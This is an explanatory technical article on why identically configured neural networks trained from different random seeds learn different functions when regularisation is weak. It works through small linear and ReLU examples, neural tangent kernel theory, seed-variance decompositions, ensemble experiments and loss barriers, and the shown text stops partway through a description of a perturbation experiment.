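# Why identical neural networks trained from different random seeds learn different functions when regularisation is weak

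## What is a random seed in training, and when are two trained networks different functions?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons combine an input x with the weights to produce an output f(x), such as a price or a probability for each of ten kinds of object. Training sets the weights from examples. It usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so training the same network twice on the same data, changing only the random draws, produces two different sets of weights. The two networks often fit the training data equally well but give different outputs for new inputs. How much they differ depends partly on regularisation, which means penalties and other constraints that narrow the choice of function further than the data alone do.

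### Training and the seed

The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones, the targets, on the training examples. In regression, where the targets are real numbers, it is usually the average squared error. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program takes a small group of examples, a batch, works out the gradient (the direction in weight space in which the loss on that batch rises fastest) and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

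θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

Here θₜ is the list of all the weights after t steps, gₜ is the gradient on the current batch, and η is the step size. An epoch is one pass through all the examples. A run is one complete training of the network, which may take one epoch or several hundred.

A random seed, as Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, explains, is a number that starts a pseudorandom number generator. The generator is an ordinary algorithm. Its output looks random, but the same seed produces the same sequence every time. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the places where randomness enters a run:

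- initialisation, the random weights a network has before training, which often come from a bell curve centred on zero;
- data order, the sequence in which the program groups examples into batches, often with a new shuffle every epoch;
- data augmentation, which alters each example at random, for instance by flipping or cropping an image;
- dropout and similar methods, which switch off a random subset of neurons at each step;
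- low-level operations on parallel hardware, whose results can vary slightly from one execution to the next.

The first four take a seed. Hardware variation does not; a programmer can only switch it off, usually at some cost in speed.

Few runs use every item on the list. The language models in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) had only two sources of randomness, initialisation and data order, each with its own seed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) used three separate seeds for its image classifiers, so it could change the order of the altered images while keeping the images themselves the same. The seed in a published result can also control less than a reader would assume. An appendix to *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, states that the seed controlled initialisation and dropout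 but not data shuffling. All three runs in each comparison therefore used the data in the same order, so the spread between them left out one of the main sources of variation.

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes training as the repeated use of one update rule, θₜ₊₁ = T(θₜ; ξₜ₊₁), where ξ stands for everything random about that step (the batch, the augmentation and the behaviour of the hardware). The starting weights θ₀ and the ξ at every step together determine the final weights. Changing any of them will generally change the final weights, though how much each source contributes is a separate question.

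### Why the same seed does not guarantee the same run

The hardware term in ξ comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of a sum can affect its result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and the order in which it combines the pieces can depend on timing, on the chip, or on how many chips share the work.

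The resulting errors are tiny, but they can grow because training feeds each step's result into the next. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained a standard image classifier five times with the same initialisation and batches on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On an ordinary processor (a CPU), the five networks agreed on every test image. On a GPU, the networks' weights diverged within 100 steps, and pairs of finished networks gave different answers on 3.7% of the test images. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for a widely used machine-learning library, still warns that the same seed may give different results on a CPU and a GPU.

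Engineers have since shown that exact repetition across machines is possible with extra engineering. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with about 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can replay any single step on a different kind of chip and get the same bits. To do this, they forced one order of addition everywhere. They also needed a new random number generator, because the sequence that a given seed produces is different on a CPU, on NVIDIA's graphics chips and on Apple's. Finally, they rebuilt the data loader, because in conventional ones the number of machines working in parallel changes the order of the batches.

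*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training. Their method, for a 4-bit number format, kept the training of an 8-billion-parameter language model identical to the last bit on AMD and NVIDIA chips over 200 steps. It added 11.8% to 60.5% to the time per step for the larger inputs they tried on the AMD chips. Exact repetition helps with debugging and audits, but it doesn't make networks trained from different seeds more alike.

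### Different weights, same function

Two runs almost never end at the same weights, but that alone does not make them different functions. Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁x + b₁) + a₂ max(0, w₂x + b₂)

Each neuron is a ReLU, which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. The first neuron has weights w₁ = 1, b₁ = 0, a₁ = 2, and the second has w₂ = 1, b₂ = −1, a₂ = −2. The network's output is zero up to x = 0, rises to 2 at x = 1 and stays there. Written as one list, the weights are (1, 0, 2, 1, −1, −2).

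Swapping the two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list to (1, −1, −2, 1, 0, 2). In weight space the two networks are about 5.8 apart, more than the length of either list as a vector (about 3.3). Yet every output is the same, because f(x) is the same sum with its two terms exchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule for a hidden layer of any width, which holds for the same reason: the order of the terms does not change a sum (rounding aside). Ten hidden neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, generally all with different lists of weights, without changing the function.

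This is permutation symmetry, one of several symmetries in neural networks. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), by Zhao, Walters and Yu, describes another, called rescaling. Doubling the weights going into a ReLU neuron and halving the weight coming out also leaves the function unchanged. Trained networks should therefore be compared by their learned functions, meaning their maps from inputs to outputs, because the distance between their weights is a poor measure of how much those functions differ.

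### Different functions, same fit

The same little network can also show a real difference. Keep the two hidden neurons as they were, max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), and let training adjust only a₁ and a₂. Suppose there are two training points, with target 0 at x = 0 and target 2 at x = 2. At x = 0 both neurons output zero, so the network fits the first point whatever the weights. At x = 2 the neurons output 2 and 1, so a perfect fit requires 2a₁ + a₂ = 2. That is one equation for two unknowns, with a whole line of solutions. Three of them:

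| Output weights (a₁, a₂) | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | f(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three networks have zero training loss, but their outputs differ between the training points. At x = 1 the output equals a₁, which can be any number. The first two networks are different functions even though they are only about 2.2 apart in weight space, much closer than the swapped pair above.

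A network is overparameterised when it has more adjustable weights than the training data can determine, as here. Fitting every training target exactly is called interpolation, and large networks have more than enough weights to do it. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can match any n target values on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction uses d weights to project every input onto a line, n to place one threshold per example along that line, and n output weights to fit the target values. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so the construction needs 103,072 weights to match one target number per image, which is small by current standards.

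The theorem only shows that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent finds such weights in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reports that deep networks can learn randomly assigned labels on real images almost perfectly, while their accuracy on new images stays at chance. We can therefore infer very little from a perfect fit to the training data about what a network computes on other inputs.

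### Regularisation, and what makes it weak

Something other than the data has to settle the rest. The most common explicit device is the L2 penalty, which adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength. In the gradient step this becomes weight decay, a slight shrinking of every weight at each update:

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) θₜ − η gₜ

The penalty and the shrinking step are equivalent for plain gradient descent, but not for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately. In the two-point example, a₁² + a₂² is smallest on the line of solutions at (0.8, 0.4), so a small penalty on the output weights selects a function with f(1) close to 0.8. The penalty does not remove permutation symmetry, since swapped copies have the same sum of squares, but this is harmless because they are the same function.

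Another way to regularise is early stopping, which means ending the run before the training loss reaches its minimum. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that in linear regression its statistical effects are comparable to those of an L2 penalty. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a regression model trained with a suitable quadratic penalty on the weights and no early stopping ended with exactly the same weights as one trained with early stopping and no penalty. However, a run that stops early also stays nearer to its starting weights, which depend on the seed.

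Gradient descent has regularising effects even without a penalty or early stopping, which researchers call implicit regularisation. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* examines one example, in which finite steps act roughly like a penalty on steep regions of the loss, and larger steps strengthen the effect. Implicit regularisation helps explain why interpolation often does not harm predictions, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) and others call benign overfitting. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes the general idea as a soft inductive bias, by which a learning method favours some functions without ruling out the others. Such a bias can leave many good functions available, so two seeds may lead to different ones.

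For comparing seeds, regularisation is weak when the penalties and other constraints are too slight to select one function among those that fit the data within the training time used. Training time matters because a small penalty acts slowly. In the two-point example, any positive λ gives the penalised loss a single lowest point, so a long enough run with suitable steps would reach the same function from any start. But when λ is tiny, the pull towards that point is also tiny, and a run of ordinary length can end long before it gets there.

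### Seed variance and disagreement

Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, treat each run as a random draw from a distribution over functions. For regression the natural summary of that distribution is the seed variance, the variance at a given input of the predictions of runs that differ only in seed:

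V(x) = average over seeds s of [fₛ(x) − m(x)]²

where fₛ is the function learned from seed s and m(x) is the average prediction over seeds. If the three networks in the table were equally likely outcomes, V would be zero at both training points and 2/3 at x = 1 and at x = 3. Seed variance belongs to an input, and a run-to-run comparison on the training data alone would miss it entirely here.

For classifiers, the usual measure is disagreement, the share of inputs on which two trained networks give different answers. Bhojanapalli and colleagues call it churn. They prove that it cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, and point out that it can be zero even when both networks make mistakes. For example, two binary classifiers with 95% accuracy each make 50 errors on 1,000 inputs. If they get the same 50 inputs wrong, they agree on every input, because with only two classes their wrong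 answers must match. If they share no errors, they disagree on 100 inputs, or 10%. In general, their disagreement is 10% minus twice the share of inputs that both get wrong, which is 9.5% if their errors are independent.

Two networks with equal accuracy can therefore be different functions, and trained networks do differ in practice. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues varied all the random draws in training on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed near 91.7% (± 0.1), but pairs of networks disagreed on about 8% of the test images, roughly half the maximum that their error rates allowed. Networks with equal test scores can differ even more on other kinds of input, which is called underspecification.

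Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about which function is right. More data would reduce epistemic uncertainty but would not remove aleatoric uncertainty. In the two-point example, the uncertainty about the value at x = 1 is epistemic, because one noise-free training point there would settle it.

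## Why does weak regularisation leave a trace of the starting weights?

Gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that change the outputs on the training examples. An overparameterised model has many other directions, and if the model is linear, training without a penalty leaves the starting weights' components along them unchanged. An L2 penalty would shrink these components towards zero, but a small penalty does this so slowly that training usually ends first. A model with two weights is enough to show this, and much of the theory of very wide networks is the same calculation with more weights.

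### Two weights and one data point

Suppose we train the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on a single example, with input x = (1, 1) and target y = 2. The squared loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², so any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example exactly.

The slope of this loss is the same for both weights, 2(w₁ + w₂ − 2). Every step of gradient descent therefore adds the same amount to w₁ and to w₂. The sum of the weights moves to 2, while the difference w₁ − w₂ stays at its starting value. Three different starts end at three different solutions:

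| Starting weights | Final weights | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

All three models output 0 at (1, 1) before training, so their training losses are equal at every step, but after training they predict 1, 2 and 0 at the new input (1, 0).

Suppose each seed draws the two starting weights independently, with mean 0 and variance σ². The final value of w₁ is 1 plus half the starting difference w₁ − w₂, so the variance of the output across seeds at (1, 0) is σ²/2, half of what it was before training. At (1, 1) the variance is zero. At (1, −1) the output is w₁ − w₂, and its variance stays at its initial value of 2σ² however long training lasts.

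### The general result for linear models

With n training examples and p weights, let X be the table whose rows are the training inputs and y the list of targets. The gradient of the squared loss is 2Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Each step moves w along some combination of those inputs, and any component of w at right angles to all of them never changes. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives the end point for small enough steps:

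final weights = w\* + ŵ₀

Here w\* is the minimum-norm solution, the best fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, and ŵ₀ is the component of the starting weights at right angles to every training input. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes ŵ₀ as the component not "seen" by the data. In the two-weight model, w\* is (1, 1). The starts (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are both at right angles to the training input, so they remain unchanged in the final weights. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) states the same result geometrically, saying that when an exact fit exists, gradient descent ends at the one closest to its starting point.

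The output at a new input x is w\*·x + ŵ₀·x. The second term is zero whenever x is a linear combination of training inputs, so all runs agree on such inputs, but it can be large when most of x lies outside the span of the training inputs. The training data usually leave most of weight space unconstrained. For example, a linear model with a million weights and 50,000 training examples has at least 950,000 independent directions in which training never changes the starting weights.

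The formula does not depend on data order, because the gradient on a batch is also a combination of training inputs. Two runs of plain gradient descent that start from the same weights and fit every example exactly must therefore end at the same weights, even if they see the data in different orders. All the seed variance in this model comes from initialisation. This does not hold for networks that are not close to linear, or for optimisers such as Adam that rescale the step for each weight.

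### How slowly a small penalty works

Adding the penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss leaves a single best solution, w₁ = w₂ = 2/(2 + λ), which is about 0.995 for each weight when λ = 0.01. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* proves more generally that, for any positive λ, gradient descent with small enough steps converges to the same point regardless of the start, and that this point differs from the minimum-norm solution by an amount of order λ.

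How long the trace of the start lasts depends on λ. Let t be the number of steps times the step size. For very small steps, the sum and the difference of the weights evolve separately:

- the gap between w₁ + w₂ and its final value shrinks as exp(−(4 + 2λ)t);
- the difference w₁ − w₂ shrinks as exp(−2λt).

With λ = 0.01 the two rates are 4.02 and 0.02, so the model fits the data about 200 times faster than it loses the trace of its starting weights. The next table shows the three runs with a step size of 0.1.

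| Steps | Output at (1, 1), all runs | Output at (1, 0), start (0, 0) | Start (1, −1) | Start (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.978 | 0.989 | 1.969 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 1.990 | 0.995 | 1.814 | 0.176 |
| 1,000 | 1.990 | 0.995 | 1.130 | 0.860 |
| 3,000 | 1.990 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.993 |

After 10 steps, the training output is within 1% of its final value, and the predictions at (1, 0) are almost as far apart as they would be without a penalty. After 100 steps, 82% of that difference remains. Shrinking it to 1% takes about 2,300 steps, and would take about 230,000 with λ = 0.0001.

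The trace therefore depends on the product λt. In this model, a penalty is weak when λt is well below 1 when training stops. The penalty removes more of the trace over a longer run, so early stopping helps preserve it.

The trace also depends on what the penalty pulls the weights towards. A penalty on the distance from the starting weights, λ‖w − w₀‖², rather than the distance from zero, exerts no pull on w₁ − w₂ as long as that difference keeps its starting value. The trace is then permanent, however large λ is and however long training runs. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) plots both penalties for a closely related model, (θ₁ + θ₂)x with one data point. Under the penalty towards zero, the weights reach the line of exact fits and then slide along it, whereas under the penalty towards the start they stay where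 they arrived. Some methods of uncertainty estimation deliberately pull the weights towards random values to keep the members of an ensemble different.

### Why very wide networks behave almost like linear models

The output of a neural network is not linear in its weights, but over a short enough distance almost any smooth function is close to a straight line. Near the starting weights θ₀,

f(x, θ) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

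where f₀ is the initial function, the one the network computes before training, and ∇f₀(x) lists how much the output at x would change per unit change in each weight. Seen as a function of θ, this is a linear model in which ∇f₀(x) takes the place of the input x.

The linear approximation is useful only if training moves the weights a short distance. Width helps because more weights contribute to the change in the network's output, so each needs to change less. For a network with one hidden layer of h neurons, the bounds in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* imply that the total distance the weights move shrinks in proportion to 1/√h. The approximation error shrinks at least as fast.

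In the linear model, a training step on one input changes the output at another by an amount proportional to the dot product of the two inputs. The corresponding quantity for a network is the neural tangent kernel:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f₀(x) · ∇f₀(x′)

A large value means that a step on x′ changes the output at x a lot. In very wide networks with the standard scaling of the weights, the kernel is nearly constant during training. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use a closed formula for the function that such a network has learned at the end of training, given squared loss, small steps and no penalty:

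f(x) = f₀(x) + Q(x, X)(Y − f₀(X)), with Q(x, X) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹

X now stands for the n training inputs and Y for their targets, so Y − f₀(X) is the list of the untrained network's n errors. Θ(X, X) is the n × n table of kernel values between training inputs, and Θ(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and each training input. Q(x, X) is a row of n numbers giving how much of the correction at each training input carries over to x. If x is a training input, Q has a 1 in that input's position and 0 elsewhere, and the formula returns its target.

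The two-weight model is a special case because its gradient ∇f₀(x) is x. The kernel is 1 between (1, 0) and (1, 1) and 2 between (1, 1) and itself, so Q = 1/2. With starting weights (1, −1), the initial outputs are 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (1, 1). The formula gives 1 + ½(2 − 0) = 2 at (1, 0), as in the first table.

A penalty also acts slowly in wide networks. *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L₂ regularization* (2020) shows that very wide networks with a small L2 penalty follow the linear model until a time of order 1/λ. After that, the whole function decays towards zero, whereas in the two-weight model only the trace of the starting weights does. In an infinitely wide network, the data's effect on any single weight is negligible compared with the penalty's, so all the weights shrink and the kernel shrinks with them. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in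 Wide Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same collapse for infinitely wide networks under this scaling, but finds that networks whose features change during training settle on a nonzero function. Finite-width networks did not collapse in the 2020 experiments either.

Penalising the distance from the starting weights avoids the collapse. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) proves that wide networks trained with this kind of regularisation stay close to the linear model throughout training. However, the trained network still keeps a trace of its starting weights, which is a drawback if the aim is for different seeds to agree.

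### What remains of the initial function

Rearranging the formula for f(x) separates the influence of the targets from the influence of the start:

f(x) = Q(x, X)Y + [f₀(x) − Q(x, X)f₀(X)]

The first term is what a network with the same kernel would learn if its initial function were zero everywhere. If we instead trained that zero-initialised network to match the original initial function f₀ at the training inputs, it would learn Q(x, X)f₀(X). The bracket is the part of f₀ that this training would fail to reproduce, and it is the trace of the starting weights.

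This is Theorem 2 of *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019). The theorem assumes a fixed kernel. It holds for a broad class of regression losses because, in this setting, the choice of loss affects the path of training but not its end point. In one experiment, networks with two hidden layers of 500 neurons learned four points of the curve sin(4x) from the same starting weights. Training with squared errors and with fourth powers of the errors gave almost the same function, including between the training points.

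The bracket is zero at every training input, and it shrinks elsewhere as the training set grows, because more points determine the initial function more closely. The remainder tends to be the rapidly varying part of f₀, since networks usually fit smooth patterns more readily. Zhang and colleagues observed this in a network with hidden layers of 5,000 neurons and ten training points from the same curve. After training, it passed through all ten points but fluctuated between them, and the formula predicted the fluctuations accurately. Their starting weights were ten times the size of a common default, which made the effect much easier to see than in an ordinary run.

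Theorem 3 in the same paper shows what this does to accuracy. Suppose that the initial function averages to zero over seeds, as it does with the usual symmetric random weights. The error of a trained network at x is then the sum of two parts: the error of the zero-start fit, which is the same for every seed, and the bracket, which averages to zero. When the sum is squared and averaged over seeds, the cross term drops out:

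average squared error = squared error of the zero-start fit + average squared size of the bracket

The last term can't be negative, so a random initial function adds error on average. With a fixed kernel, this term equals the seed variance, V(x), summed over inputs.

An individual seed can still have a smaller error than the zero start. In the two-weight model, suppose the starts (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are equally likely, so that the predictions at (1, 0) are 2 and 0. The zero start predicts 1. If the correct value is 2, the two seeds have squared errors of 0 and 4, which average 2, and the zero start has a squared error of 1. If the correct value is 1, both seeds have a squared error of 1 and the zero start has none. In both cases, the random start adds 1 to the average squared error, which equals the variance of the predictions across seeds. Averaging the predictions of many seeds would remove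 this added error, because their deviations from the zero-start prediction cancel.

### Cancelling the initial function

Setting all the weights to zero would also make the initial function zero, but a network with several layers could not train from there. The gradient for each layer's weights is multiplied by the weights of the other layers, so it is zero when all the weights are zero. Very small starting weights make training slow and take the network out of the regime in which the formula holds.

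Zhang and colleagues proposed antisymmetrical initialisation instead. It uses two copies of the network with identical starting weights and takes a scaled difference of their outputs:

g(x) = (√2/2) f(x, θ) − (√2/2) f(x, θ′), with θ = θ′ at the start

The copies cancel exactly before training, whatever the seed, so g starts at zero everywhere. Training then changes the copies in opposite ways, and their difference begins to fit the data. The factor √2/2 keeps the kernel unchanged because each copy contributes half of the original kernel. An older method duplicates only the last hidden layer, with opposite output weights. It also makes the initial function zero, but it changes the kernel by doubling the contributions of the last two layers and removing those of earlier layers.

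In the 2019 experiments, a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons had a much lower test error on Boston house prices with the cancelled start than without it. The network was trained on 400 homes and tested on 106, and its starting weights were again large, five times the default. The cancelled start also sped up training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where a network with four hidden layers of 400 neurons passed 90% test accuracy after one epoch. The theory does not cover that network, because it was narrower and trained with a classification loss.

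Antisymmetrical initialisation doubles the number of weights, and it does not remove all differences between networks trained from different seeds, because the gradients ∇f₀(x) and the kernel built from them still depend on the random starting weights.

### Variance from the random kernel

For a network with one hidden layer, the kernel is an average of h independent random terms, one for each hidden neuron, plus a constant. The variance of this average falls as 1/h, so the kernel is the same for every seed at infinite width but differs between seeds at finite width. Two finite networks with the same initial function could therefore still learn different functions from the same targets.

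Kobayashi and colleagues worked out how the two sources combine. Their approximation to the seed variance of a wide network is a sum of four terms, with a remainder that falls as 1/h²:

V(x) ≈ Vₐ(x) + V_c(x) + Vᵢ(x) + V_cor(x)

The first term is the variance due to the initial function, calculated as if every seed had the average kernel. Let K(x, x′) be the covariance over seeds between the initial outputs at x and x′. Then

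Vₐ(x) = K(x, x) + Q K(X, X) Qᵀ − 2 Q K(X, x)

with Q computed from the average kernel. In the two-weight model K(x, x′) is σ² times the dot product of x and x′, so at (1, 0) the formula gives σ² + ½σ² − σ² = σ²/2, the value found earlier.

This part of the spread, Vₐ, depends on the training inputs and the architecture but not on the targets Y. It also persists as the network gets wider, because the standard scaling keeps the initial outputs roughly the same size at every width. Under these assumptions, infinitely wide networks with different seeds still learn different functions.

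V_c is the variance due to the random kernel alone, with the initial function removed, and it depends on the targets. Vᵢ comes from the interaction between the kernel and the initial function, and V_cor comes from correlations. All three terms fall as 1/h.

Kobayashi and colleagues prove the behaviour of the kernel terms only for one hidden layer, and extend the decomposition to deeper networks by an informal argument. At finite width, the variance over all possible starts is infinite, because rare starts make the table Θ(X, X) almost impossible to invert. The formula instead describes the spread in a finite sample of runs, where such starts almost never occur.

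The 1/h terms survive ordinary training, during which the kernel changes slightly, if that change also falls as 1/h. Earlier work had proved only the slower rate of 1/√h, but the measurements are more consistent with 1/h. In networks with one hidden layer trained on 500 MNIST digits, the kernel changed by 22% during training at width 512, by 14% at 1,024, by 6.8% at 2,048 and by 3.7% at 4,096. With two hidden layers the change was larger, falling from 35% to 7.0% as width increased.

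In groups of 100 linearised networks trained on small subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, V_c and Vᵢ fell in proportion to 1/h at every depth tried, in line with the informal argument. The size of each term varied a lot with the architecture and the data.

### Ensembles with one source removed

A deep ensemble combines the predictions of networks trained from different seeds. Many people use the variance between these predictions to flag unfamiliar inputs, such as a photograph of clothing given to networks trained on digits. If the variance has two sources, removing one should change how well this works, and Kobayashi and colleagues tested that.

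They removed the initial function by subtracting it from each network's output from the start of training, so every member began at zero and only the kernel differed. To remove the randomness of the kernel, they gave all members the same starting weights and subtracted the shared initial function. They then added the output of a different untrained random network to each member, so the members had different initial functions but the same gradients at the start.

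The detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has a higher variance than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The networks in the next table learned by ordinary gradient descent from 1,000 images, either CIFAR-10 photographs or MNIST digits. The unfamiliar images were house numbers (SVHN) and scenes (LSUN) for the CIFAR-10 networks, and clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and Japanese characters (K-MNIST) for the MNIST networks.

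| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 accuracy | SVHN | LSUN | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST | K-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.7% | 0.516 | 0.789 | 91.4% | 0.971 | 0.986 |
| Initial function removed | 37.5% | 0.562 | 0.691 | 89.7% | 0.937 | 0.968 |
| Kernel randomness removed | 30.5% | 0.509 | 0.758 | 90.7% | 0.978 | 0.987 |

On MNIST, the variance from the initial function was a better signal than the variance from the kernel. Removing the kernel's randomness slightly improved detection of both clothing and Japanese characters, while removing the initial function made it worse. The order was the same for ensembles trained on the full MNIST set, where the scores for clothing were 0.988 without the kernel's randomness, 0.974 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.924 without the initial function.

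The CIFAR-10 results are less consistent. Removing the initial function hurt with scenes and helped with house numbers, although no version did much better than guessing on house numbers. Removing the kernel's randomness lowered accuracy by nine points. Plots for a toy problem with two inputs suggest why the best source of variance might depend on the data. The variance from the initial function grew with distance from the training points, while the variance from the kernel depended mostly on the angle. An unfamiliar image can be far from the training set by one of these measures and close by the other.

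Ordinary networks and their linear approximations gave similar scores at this scale (such as 0.789 and 0.809 for scenes), which supports applying the theory to networks like these. Kobayashi and colleagues also found only tiny differences between training on all 1,000 digits at once and training in batches. This fits the right-angle argument, which implies that the order of the data should have little effect in a nearly linear network.

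### Where the theory stops

Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. This loss never reaches zero at finite weights, because a more confident correct answer always lowers it. The weights keep growing, so there is no exact fit nearest to the starting weights, which is why Zhang and colleagues exclude this loss from their theorems.

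Suppose the two-weight model assigns an input to the positive class when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero, and (1, 1) belongs to that class. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−(w₁ + w₂))). Its gradient still changes both weights equally, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value, but w₁ + w₂ now grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of t. At (1, 0) the output is w₁, which is half the total of that fixed difference and the growing sum, so every start eventually gives the positive class. This takes until about t = 4 from (−1, 1) and about t = 11,000 from (−5, 5). At (1, −1) the output is always the starting difference, so the start decides the class permanently. How much of the trace remains in a classifier depends on the input, the size of the starting weights and when training stops.

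There is some evidence that a trace of the starting weights remains in realistic classifiers. Kobayashi and colleagues trained ensembles of eight Wide ResNets, a large type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy until the training loss was close to zero. Removing the initial function before training still affected how well the ensembles detected unfamiliar images. It improved detection on most of the image sets tested, the reverse of the result on MNIST. The evidence for the improvement is modest, since they marked a score as better when p was below 0.2, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05.

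In the other limit, the network's features change, meaning that training substantially alters what the hidden layers compute. The kernel then depends on the whole course of training, so the formula with a fixed Q no longer applies. Whittle and colleagues give a small example, the model θ₁θ₂x with target 1 at x = 1. The exact fits lie on the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1. Without a penalty, gradient descent with very small steps keeps θ₁² − θ₂² at its starting value, so the imbalance between the two weights preserves a trace of the start. A penalty λ(θ₁² + θ₂²) shrinks this imbalance as exp(−4λt), which is again slow when λ is small. All the exact fits here compute the same function, so the example only shows how the weights move. In larger networks, movement among exact fits can change the predictions on new inputs.

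Whittle and colleagues prove that curvature of this kind can also prevent a weak penalty on distance from the starting weights from recovering the solution that unpenalised training would find. In a linear model, weakening the penalty towards zero recovers that solution, but in a wide network that learns features, it generally leads to a different one. The network first fits the data and seems to settle at the unpenalised solution, then drifts away from it along the set of weights that fit the data exactly. A short run may end before the drift is visible, so the stopping time again helps determine which function the network learns.

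Removing the trace of the starting weights does not always help. Whittle and colleagues took networks already trained on other data and trained them further to estimate people's ages from photographs or predict the scores of written reviews. Strong penalties sharply increased the test error, whether they pulled the weights towards zero or towards their starting values. Weak penalties combined with early stopping did not, and the type of penalty then made little difference. The earlier training had given the starting weights useful features, which the strong penalties damaged.

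## When in training do runs separate, and which source of randomness separates them?

In the linear models of the previous section, only the starting weights made runs differ. The loss of an ordinary network has many separate minima, and a small difference early in training can decide which one a run reaches. Small image classifiers are extremely sensitive to such differences at the first step, but much less so after 0.5% of training. Changing either the initialisation or the data order is enough to separate two runs. In experiments that vary one at a time, each produces at least half of the spread in scores that comes from varying all the sources of randomness together.

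### The loss barrier

To check whether two networks have reached the same minimum, researchers move in a straight line from one list of weights to the other and record the loss on the way. The loss barrier is the largest rise along that line:

barrier(θ, θ′) = max over α from 0 to 1 of { L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − [αL(θ) + (1 − α)L(θ′)] }

Here L is the training loss and α is the position on the line. The term in square brackets is a weighted average of the losses at the two ends, so a difference between those two losses does not count as a barrier. Kwok and colleagues evaluate the loss at 11 evenly spaced values of α.

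Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is zero. Averaging their weights then gives a network that fits the training data about as well as they do. A convex (bowl-shaped) loss has no barriers, so a positive barrier means that a ridge of higher loss lies between the two networks.

The barrier describes the loss between two sets of weights, so two networks can compute different functions with no barrier between them, or the same function despite a high one. In the two-weight model of the previous section, the solutions (2, 0) and (0, 2) have a barrier of zero because the weights add up to 2 everywhere on the line between them. Yet at the input (1, 0), the first predicts 2 and the second predicts 0.

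The opposite happens with the two-neuron network whose neurons we swapped in the first section. Halfway between the original and the swapped copy, both output weights are zero, so the network outputs zero everywhere. With targets of 0 and 2 at the two training points, its average squared error is 2. The original and the copy both have zero error, so the barrier between them is 2 even though they compute the same function.

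### Disturbing a copy of a network

Kwok and colleagues used barriers to find out when training is sensitive to small changes. Their experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network from random weights up to step t.
2. Copy it, and add a small disturbance to the weights of one copy.
3. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, the same image alterations and deterministic hardware settings.
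4. Measure the barrier between the finished networks.

Without a disturbance, the two copies end up identical, so any difference at the end comes from the disturbance. The disturbance was either the gradient from one extra batch, rescaled to a chosen size, or random noise drawn in the same way as the initial weights. Its size is measured relative to that of the starting weights.

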